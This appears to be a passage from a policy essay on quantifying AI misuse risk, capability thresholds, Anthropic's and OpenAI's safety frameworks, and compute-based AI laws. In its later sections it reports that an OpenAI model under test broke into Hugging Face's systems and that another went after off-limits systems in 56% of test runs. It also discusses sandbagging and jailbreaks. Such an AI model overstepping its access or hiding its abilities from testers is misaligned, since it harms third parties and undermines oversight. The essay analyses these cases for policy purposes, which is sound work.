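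An attacker has to get into the network, gain higher privileges there, move to other machines and so on. The model includes the probability of each step given that the previous one worked, and the chance of success is itself the product of these probabilities.

Murray and colleagues start with a baseline for attackers who don't use AI, drawn from past cases and threat reports. They then ask experts how each factor would change if the attacker had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems come from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. Experts repeat the estimate for five problems of increasing difficulty. When a developer tests a new model, analysts can then use its score to look up the estimated damage. Each expert also gives a plausible range, and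 a computer samples from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damages.

Estimating harm this way takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Estimating one of the nine risk models, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

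For the ransomware model, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in damage predicted by the humans was in some cases more than ten times that predicted by the simulated experts. The other eight models rely on simulated experts, whose estimates were lower than the humans' in the only comparison available.

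With that caution, expected damage rises in seven of the nine models when attackers use the AI of late 2025, with the largest relative increase for simple phishing. It falls in the other two, which cover espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average, so the decrease is probably at least partly an artefact.

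Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they have more confidence in comparisons. For example, attackers without AI in the ransomware model fail more often at gaining higher privileges than at moving between machines, while attackers with the AI of late 2025 fail more often at moving between machines. A government that subsidises security for small firms could therefore reconsider which defence it pays for. To estimate the subsidy's effect, an analyst would lower the attacker's chance of success at the step the defence protects and recalculate the expected damage. Halving that chance would halve the expected damage if nothing else changed.

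### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same idea to an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes on purpose. Its model uses six numbers: the number of people at a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

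Righetti defines the capability as a result that a laboratory trial could produce. AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points, and help plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of experts. He estimates that, without further precautions, the annual probability of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, which he notes is enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework. Six experts who reviewed the model gave a median of 0.1%, and five superforecasters gave a median of 0.6%.

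The condition is a gain of 10 points in a trial, so trial results can be used directly in the model. In the 2026 trial, the group with AI did slightly worse, although the participants and tasks weren't quite the ones Righetti specifies. The better estimate for the models of mid-2025 is therefore much closer to his baseline than to 1.0%.

The survey and the model give estimates of similar size, but they support each other less than this similarity suggests. Righetti wrote the model and co-authored both the 2025 forecasting study and the laboratory trial. The estimates also describe different events, because his model counts only epidemics that cause at least 10,000 deaths and excludes those caused by accidents or states.

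GovAI, the research organisation that published his model, has since used the method for computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, reports survey respondents' estimates of the probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. The median estimate roughly triples when respondents assume that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the best kind of exploit. The survey took place in 2025, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, so the answers may already be out of date.

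### Can anyone check the numbers?

An estimate of harm can leave out a necessary step. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and found that most of them tested whether AI helps people find information and write plans. An attacker would still need materials, skills and a working laboratory. If one necessary step has a 1% chance of success, perfect AI help with all the others can't raise the overall chance above 1%. The paper therefore called for research on all the steps.

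Step-by-step models partly answer that request, and the 2026 trial supplied data on a link that had almost none. But no benchmark in SaferAI's models measures how well AI can trick an employee into giving away a password, so experts had to guess this from scores on hacking puzzles. Some of them complained that the puzzle they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

Others doubt that splitting a problem up makes the total more accurate. One commenter on SaferAI's post argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly, because they would then allow for things the model leaves out, such as more criminals trying an attack that becomes very profitable, or firms improving their defences after losing money. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and treat the factors as independent of one another. Its researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier,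 and that a single total wouldn't show which factor is responsible for it. They conceded that holding defences constant is probably the models' biggest weakness, and said they would like to run both methods and compare them.

The case for estimating harm directly is stronger if only the total is needed. But a policy acts on a particular part of the problem, and a direct estimate of the total is of little use for predicting its effect. The model's assumption that defences stay fixed matters most when predicting that effect, because a subsidy that blocks one route may send attackers down another, and the model would still credit the policy with the whole reduction in harm from the blocked route.

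Forecasts also vary widely between people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces a set of forecasts in which superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the population by the end of 2030, while 14 domain experts gave 1.22%. The experts' figure is about five times higher, a gap as large as the whole increase that experts in the 2025 study attributed to AI. Among the 77 people whom Parry and colleagues first surveyed, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's answers as well as the trial, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

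Waiting won't show which estimate is right either. Ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be only slight evidence for the lower number, because the chance of that is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and still 86% if it is 1.5%. No government can wait a century for better evidence. Righetti accepts this limit and argues for publishing the reasoning behind each number, consulting a range of experts and updating the estimates often.

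SaferAI defends imperfect numbers by pointing to the history of nuclear power. In 1975, American regulators published the first full attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor accident. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly withdrew their support in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor faults as the main source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. Similar calculations later became the basis of nuclear safety rules.

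The comparison with nuclear risk is encouraging, but it overstates how well AI risk can be modelled. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and a better alarm doesn't change how the valve behaves, whereas attackers adapt to new defences. Still, the nuclear case shows that a model can be right about where the danger lies even when its estimate of the total risk is disputed.

Cybercrime is the best place to test whether the same holds for AI. Criminals attack firms every day, so analysts could compare the predicted number of attacks, success rate and cost with insurance and police records, and correct the model within a year or two. SaferAI hasn't yet made that comparison, but it plans to and has asked people with incident data to help. Nobody will have such records for a deliberate epidemic, so the nearest substitute is to repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models.

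## Can a rule wait for the capability instead of predicting its date?

A government that can't tell whether a dangerous capability will arrive in 2027 or 2040 could write a rule that takes effect when it does. If-then commitments work this way. If a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until it is. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in September 2024.

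Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise that people can support without first agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can support the rule because it would soon bring in strong safeguards. Those who think the capability is decades away can support the rule because they would expect it to require little more than the testing until then.

### From a threat to a promised delay

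Karnofsky's main example starts with the threat of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and very few of them want to. A model that could advise as well as a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone with access to it.

The next step is to describe the capability that would make the threat serious. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire, and most companies call it a capability threshold. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing such a weapon.

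Someone then has to choose a test. The closest feasible one is a laboratory trial with a harmless organism, since a full test would mean making and releasing weapons. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most developers start with written questions, which are much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far below the threshold, but the laboratory trial described earlier suggests that one that passes may still be of little use to a beginner, so the developer then needs a harder test.

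In Karnofsky's example, the commitment also includes safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. The developer can test the protection against misuse by having a team of experts try to get around it.

Finally, a developer that can't provide these safeguards promises not to release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that the line is near. Because the developer promises to delay, the rule can work without a predicted date. Without that promise, the safeguards will be ready in time only if somebody guessed the date about right.

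### Where to draw the line

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives criteria for choosing the capability threshold. There has to be a plausible account of how the capability leads to very large harm. He looked for a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguard should also be hard to provide, because a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. These criteria exclude AI-assisted fraud, for example, because banks would respond to the first wave by improving their detection, and might prevent most of the damage that way.

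Karnofsky ends up with six candidates. Two are advising a non-expert on chemical or biological weapons and helping a state with moderate resources build far more damaging ones. Another two are strengthening such a state's cyber operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The others are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. He calls the list a sketch and says that none of the threats had yet received an in-depth public analysis.

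Even a clear line can look arbitrary if nothing explains why the safeguards should start at a 10% chance of success rather than 2% or 30%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that the line should come from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Other industries already use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

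An AI company could estimate the risk from each new model and compare it directly with such a limit. Koessler and colleagues wouldn't let that comparison determine the company's decision, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable and a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. They would mainly use the limit to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how capabilities lead to harm, and set the threshold at the capability where the risk would exceed the limit. From then on, the company would mostly test for that capability. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder to accept a little more risk once a profitable model is ready.

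Righetti's model of bioterrorism shows how a regulator might calculate a threshold, and why testing for it might be impractical. In the model, AI that adds 10 points to laboratory success and helps with planning raises the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. If a regulator will accept an increase of only 0.1 points, and the risk grows in proportion to the gain in laboratory success, the threshold would be a gain of about 1.2 points. A trial would need several thousand people in each group to detect such a small gain reliably, and the 2026 trial had fewer than 80. The regulator could justify the threshold but, unable to test for it, would have to rely on a cruder test with a wide safety margin.

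Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds should inform the choice of a capability threshold without determining it. They also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, since the acceptable level of risk depends on how one weighs harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards, which testing a model can't settle.

### The forecasts that remain

A commitment of this kind doesn't need a date for the capability, but the people who write and run it still have to make forecasts, including about which capabilities to cover. Karnofsky limited his list to those that might emerge relatively soon, and he concedes that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. If a capability has no threshold, its arrival won't trigger any safeguards. Such an omission matters less for safeguards that work against many threats, like strong security for a model's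 weights.

Developers also have to begin work on safeguards before they need them. Karnofsky expects a company that thinks a capability is N years away to hire enough people now to have the protection ready by then. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of safeguards in time. If a capability arrives sooner than a company forecast, the company has to carry out the delay it promised while it finishes the safeguards, and that delay is the most burdensome part of the promise.

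The spacing of tests depends on a forecast of speed. If an ability doubles every d months and a developer tests it every g months, then in the worst case a model crosses the line just after one test and the developer discovers it at the next. By then the ability has reached

2^(g/d)

times the threshold.

| Ability doubles every | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times the threshold | 1.8 times |
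| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

These figures assume instant results. If the test takes two months, a developer that tests every six months could learn that an ability has crossed the threshold eight months after it happened. An ability that doubles every four months would by then be at four times the threshold.

Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, which makes the safeguards due while the model is still some way below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 16 hours, the developer tests every six months, and results are immediate. The safeguards would have to be due at a horizon of under six hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or almost nine hours if it doubles every seven. People who disagree about how fast AI is improving would therefore also disagree about the size of the buffer, though this is a smaller disagreement than one over when AGI will arrive.

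Few dangerous abilities grow as smoothly as this. A model's advice on weapons may barely improve for a year and then improve sharply when a new model replaces it. Developers can reduce the problem by testing every model before its release, but a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that counts only released models would not have covered that danger.

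### Anthropic and the grey zone

Anthropic adopted one of the first if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy defined AI safety levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, especially with biological weapons. These safeguards included strong protection against misuse and enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't meet the standard.

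In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), a personal account, reports that more than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the "grey zone". A model may stay in it for a long time, too capable for its developer to call safe but without the evidence that would persuade anyone else that it is dangerous.

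The early designs did not allow for this grey zone. METR's 2023 introduction to these policies included an escape clause for a company whose competitors rush ahead. The company could continue past its own limit if it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe and that there was an immediate risk of catastrophe. A company in the grey zone can't honestly say that. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that comes early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a call for global action to succeed.

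Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a new version of the policy the next month, and led the work on it. He thinks the old policy achieved the most against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its own rules. To protect against them, Anthropic's researchers had to build filters, its engineers had to run them cheaply in every product, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless work the filters blocked. He believes the company wouldn't have done all this without a public commitment, but he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

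He is less positive about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more people and to limit how quickly data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model. But he worries that the company neglected more ordinary security work. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by the company's own technical experts.

The higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, caused the most trouble. Most people took the policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its strongest models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. RAND had also judged the highest level of security impossible at the time.

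So the commitment failed because of when Anthropic's leaders expected those capabilities to arrive, even though it was designed to work without dates. If they had expected them in 2040, there would probably have been time to develop the security, and much less reason to abandon the commitment.

Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause alone. Karnofsky argues that some competitors would treat such a pause as an opportunity, and that a company in the grey zone would look as if it were raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but he doesn't think anyone can define that situation well enough in advance to commit to it. He also describes enormous pressure to find that models were still below the next line, because otherwise the company would have had to stop. He doesn't think this pressure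 led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but a threshold with such serious consequences is clearly hard to judge fairly.

The new version separates tasks that the old one combined. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for the whole industry without promising to adopt all of them by itself. It publishes risk reports on its models, including those it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals that its staff consider ambitious but achievable. If the company misses a goal, it faces embarrassment and dissatisfied managers, but it does not automatically have to pause.

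A comment beneath Karnofsky's post argues against the change. The commenter accepts that the policy's wording always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but considers the change a broken promise, reporting that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter had also warned employees that security against state hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would end up changing the standard, and says the employees dismissed this as a lack of expertise. If Anthropic misjudged what it could do in computer security, a fairly well-understood field, there is less reason to trust its judgement on harder questions, such as whether a model has dangerous aims. The commenter also disputes the success on jailbreaks and estimates, after perhaps five hours of thought, that about ten hours of work will still defeat any model's protections.

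Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but denies that much was lost, because he doesn't believe any leading company would have paused for long on its own under such a policy. If he is right, the pledge was a weak guarantee even before Anthropic withdrew it, and anyone who relied on it was mistaken. That supports his decision to be open about it, but it also supports the critics, who don't want to depend on promises that companies can rewrite. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments wouldn't keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would eventually need regulation.

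### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for each of several dangerous abilities. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

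The framework lists safeguards for High, but for Critical it has only an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards. OpenAI had therefore defined the capability threshold but left most of the response to be decided later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already pointed out this gap.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. Like Anthropic the year before, it acted because it could not show that a model was below the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of testing systems, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet these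 requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of tasks were still on hold eleven days later. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. But the threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model.

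OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) summarises the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

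The same announcement presents the safeguards as sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, run without the usual safeguards, Sol went after off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra for a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

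The threshold had an effect. OpenAI recognised the capability before release, told the public, delayed parts of its work and spent a lot on protection. But the company never describes a complete halt, and it continued smaller-scale work under the stricter controls. Whether it kept its commitment depends on whether those controls count as the Critical standard it had promised to specify first. It was choosing the safeguards after it may already have had the capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also revising the rule.

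Choosing safeguards late has some merit. In April 2025 nobody knew what a model like Astra would be like, and a detailed list from that time might have required the wrong protections. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn against locking in safety measures prematurely. Still, OpenAI could have stated in advance what any safeguard had to achieve, such as how often an outside team could be allowed to get around it. Outsiders could then have compared the result with the promise.

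In later cases, the threshold has affected who may use a model more than whether anyone may. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, for which Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Attackers could use the same ability, so there is a good case for giving defenders access first.

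OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to customers. Reviewers assess how the model behaves and whether the protections work well, in addition to what the model can do. This catches a problem that a capability threshold alone would miss, since two models equally skilled at hacking may differ greatly in how reliably they stay within their instructions.

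### Who draws the line, and who checks it?

Each company has so far set its own thresholds. OpenAI has High and Critical, Anthropic had its safety levels, and Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels". In 2024 Google's policy, unlike the other two, didn't specify which safeguards went with which level. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI both defines "Critical" and assesses whether its own models reach it, so outsiders can't tell whether it matches another company's threshold. The institute praises OpenAI for disclosing an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest. It wants a public registry of which models have crossed which thresholds, with the evidence and the required safeguards.

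Some variety is useful while companies are still learning which thresholds and tests work, and Karnofsky hoped for this kind of experimentation. Variety becomes a problem when governments or competitors have to act on the result. A registry would at least show the differences. If regulators set a common risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, companies could keep their own tests but would have to show that each of their thresholds keeps the risk below that limit.

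Outsiders also need a way to confirm whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company as independent assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended). This is an improvement, though it bears more directly on whether the safeguards work than on whether a model has reached a threshold. Finding impartial assessors is also difficult. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only at a very high level of capability, although the company plans to start sooner.

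Even an honest assessor can miss an ability. A model may do poorly because the testers gave it bad instructions or too few tools, then do much better for a skilled user. OpenAI's framework also considers sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. When OpenAI can't get around this, its policy is to assume the highest plausible level of ability. Karnofsky proposes adding "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, no remaining test can offer much reassurance, and he thinks the developer should act as if the model may well have crossed the capability threshold.

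Both companies followed a similar rule when they acted on doubt. That rule is probably the best available way to handle undetected abilities, but it will give some models expensive safeguards they didn't need. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision may turn out to be an example, and every such case gives competitors and politicians a reason to doubt the next warning.

Another objection is that legislators usually impose a duty directly, without waiting for someone to prove that a danger has appeared. Karnofsky reports that much of the promising AI regulation that has passed or nearly passed requires developers to have a conditional policy of this general kind, but that none comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause at a set capability. In his experience, policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do.

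A direct duty is better than a capability trigger for measures that impose little burden. Developers can report serious incidents whether or not their models have crossed a threshold, so a government gains nothing by waiting. A trigger also works poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, because there may be no single capability to wait for. It is most useful for a safeguard that would be wasteful or harmful if it applied to every model, such as a ban on publishing weights. Banning publication for all models would heavily burden researchers and small firms and prevent little harm, but a ban might be justified for models that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would have to take effect before anyone published the weights of the first such model, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

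## How do laws provide for capabilities that do not exist yet?

Developers can measure a model's capabilities only after they have at least partly trained it, but they need to know earlier whether they will have to write a safety policy or notify a regulator. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore based their rules for the strongest models mainly on the amount of computation used in training, which developers have to plan in advance. Any fixed threshold goes out of date, so most of these laws also require officials to review it. A few rules go further and require companies or officials to forecast what AI will be able to do.

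### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give the standard case for using it in law, which is that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risk, and is easier to quantify than other inputs to development. They treat it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

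Developers also know the figure early. Training a large model takes a lot of planning, and developers allocate the computing power beforehand, so they should know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to this reasoning in the recitals of the EU's AI Act, the explanatory notes at the start of the law. Once developers know, they have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office. Developers could not predict a model's score on a virology test with the same confidence.

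The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as assessing that risk and reporting serious incidents. A model has this status if it has "high impact capabilities". Officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*).

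Three American states define frontier models by training compute. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model below that threshold isn't a frontier model, whatever its abilities. New York's amended RAISE Act, published on the State Senate's website, uses the same threshold and counting method. The Illinois law does too, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added independent audits.

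All three states combine the compute threshold with a revenue test. In California, any company that trains a frontier model has to publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. The company also has to publish and follow a safety framework, but only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

New York originally chose a different second test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the earlier version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. As computing gets cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen outside that version, including models from the richest companies. The revenue test keeps those companies within the law, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and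 hardly any customers could train one of the largest models in the world and have only the lighter duties.

California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Testing a threshold with a forecast

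A fixed threshold becomes less selective as training runs grow, and some simple arithmetic shows how quickly. If the largest model has used R times the threshold, and the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, the frontier passed the threshold

log(R) / log(g)

years ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had a largest published estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP as of September 2025. That is 50 times the EU line. At growth of five times a year, the frontier had passed the line about 2.4 years earlier, in the spring of 2023. At four times a year, it had done so about 2.8 years earlier. Either way, the EU's threshold was more than two years behind the frontier when the duties began in August 2025.

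The same calculation for the 10^26 FLOP threshold gives September 2024, which is too early. The largest model of 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and two public models had passed 10^26 by April 2025. Training runs grow in jumps, so the formula can easily be off by half a year.

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the total computation used for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 6.3 from past training runs and 3.4 from a forecast of chip supply and use, with three times as much weight on the second. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, with roughly 90% going to models within a factor of ten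 of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, which produced the medians and 90% ranges below.

| Year | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
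| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

If legislators tied the threshold to the largest model so far, the number of new models covered each year would stay about the same, though the ranges are wide (last column). The other columns exaggerate the contrast with fixed thresholds because they count every model released up to that point, while the last column counts only new ones. Subtracting one year's median from the next still gives about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the number of new models a regulator would have to cover each year under that fixed threshold would roughly double.

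Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their predicted range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but the test was fairly easy because they had built the model from data that included those years. They also estimated 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had counted 24, but they had entered the true size of that year's largest model. Their projections are probably too low, particularly for models far behind the frontier, because their data cover only notable models.

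Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a separate projection of similar size for the 10^26 threshold. Unnamed analysts expect about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

These figures count models, not companies, and a single company may train a dozen. Some models above the EU threshold will also fall outside the Act because nobody offers them in Europe. But the projection leaves out companies that may acquire duties of their own by substantially modifying someone else's model.

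How strict a rule can be depends partly on how many companies must follow it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act, includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* for models with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired its drafting wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. When the Code came out in 2025, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models. If they are right, rules designed for a few of the world's best-funded developers will apply to companies well behind them.

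According to Kumar and Manning, governments could respond either by lightening the duties for less risky models and hiring more people to supervise the rest, or by excluding some models altogether. They don't choose between these options, and a count of models isn't enough to decide, because it doesn't measure how dangerous the additional models would be.

### What training compute leaves out

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the previous year's compute to reach a given level of ability. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027. Under the three state laws, the later model wouldn't count as a frontier model, although it could do everything the earlier one could.

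This calls for lowering the threshold, while the growth of training runs seems to call for raising it. The right choice depends on the rule's purpose. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus is still dangerous after someone trains a larger one, so a rule against that danger needs a fixed threshold, or perhaps a falling one. If a rule is meant to give governments an early look at new abilities, its threshold should rise with the frontier. Kumar and Manning similarly say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

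What a model can do also depends on the compute used to run it. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it could not solve in a minute. Signatories of the EU Code recognise that they should consider the computing resources available when people use a model, and they may use that amount to decide when to run additional tests, but the 10^25 presumption is based only on training compute.

The split of AI compute between training and other uses is also hard to measure, and forecasts of it differ widely. One that Kumar and Manning use has training's share falling from 40% in 2024 to 20% by the end of 2027. Another, from Epoch AI, has it falling from 90% in 2024 to 70% in 2028.

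More training compute does not always produce a stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier the same year. The European rules address this by letting the Commission designate a model for its capabilities, but legislators would have to change the definition in the state laws.

Outsiders are also losing the ability to check how much compute was used to train a model. Nobody seems to have published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 so far, whereas Kumar and Manning's median projection is 24 by the end of 2026. Perhaps the projection was too high, or the public count misses models whose developers don't disclose their training compute. A regulator can ask the developer, but a researcher or journalist may have no figure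 with which to check whether a company is complying.

### Who can move the threshold?

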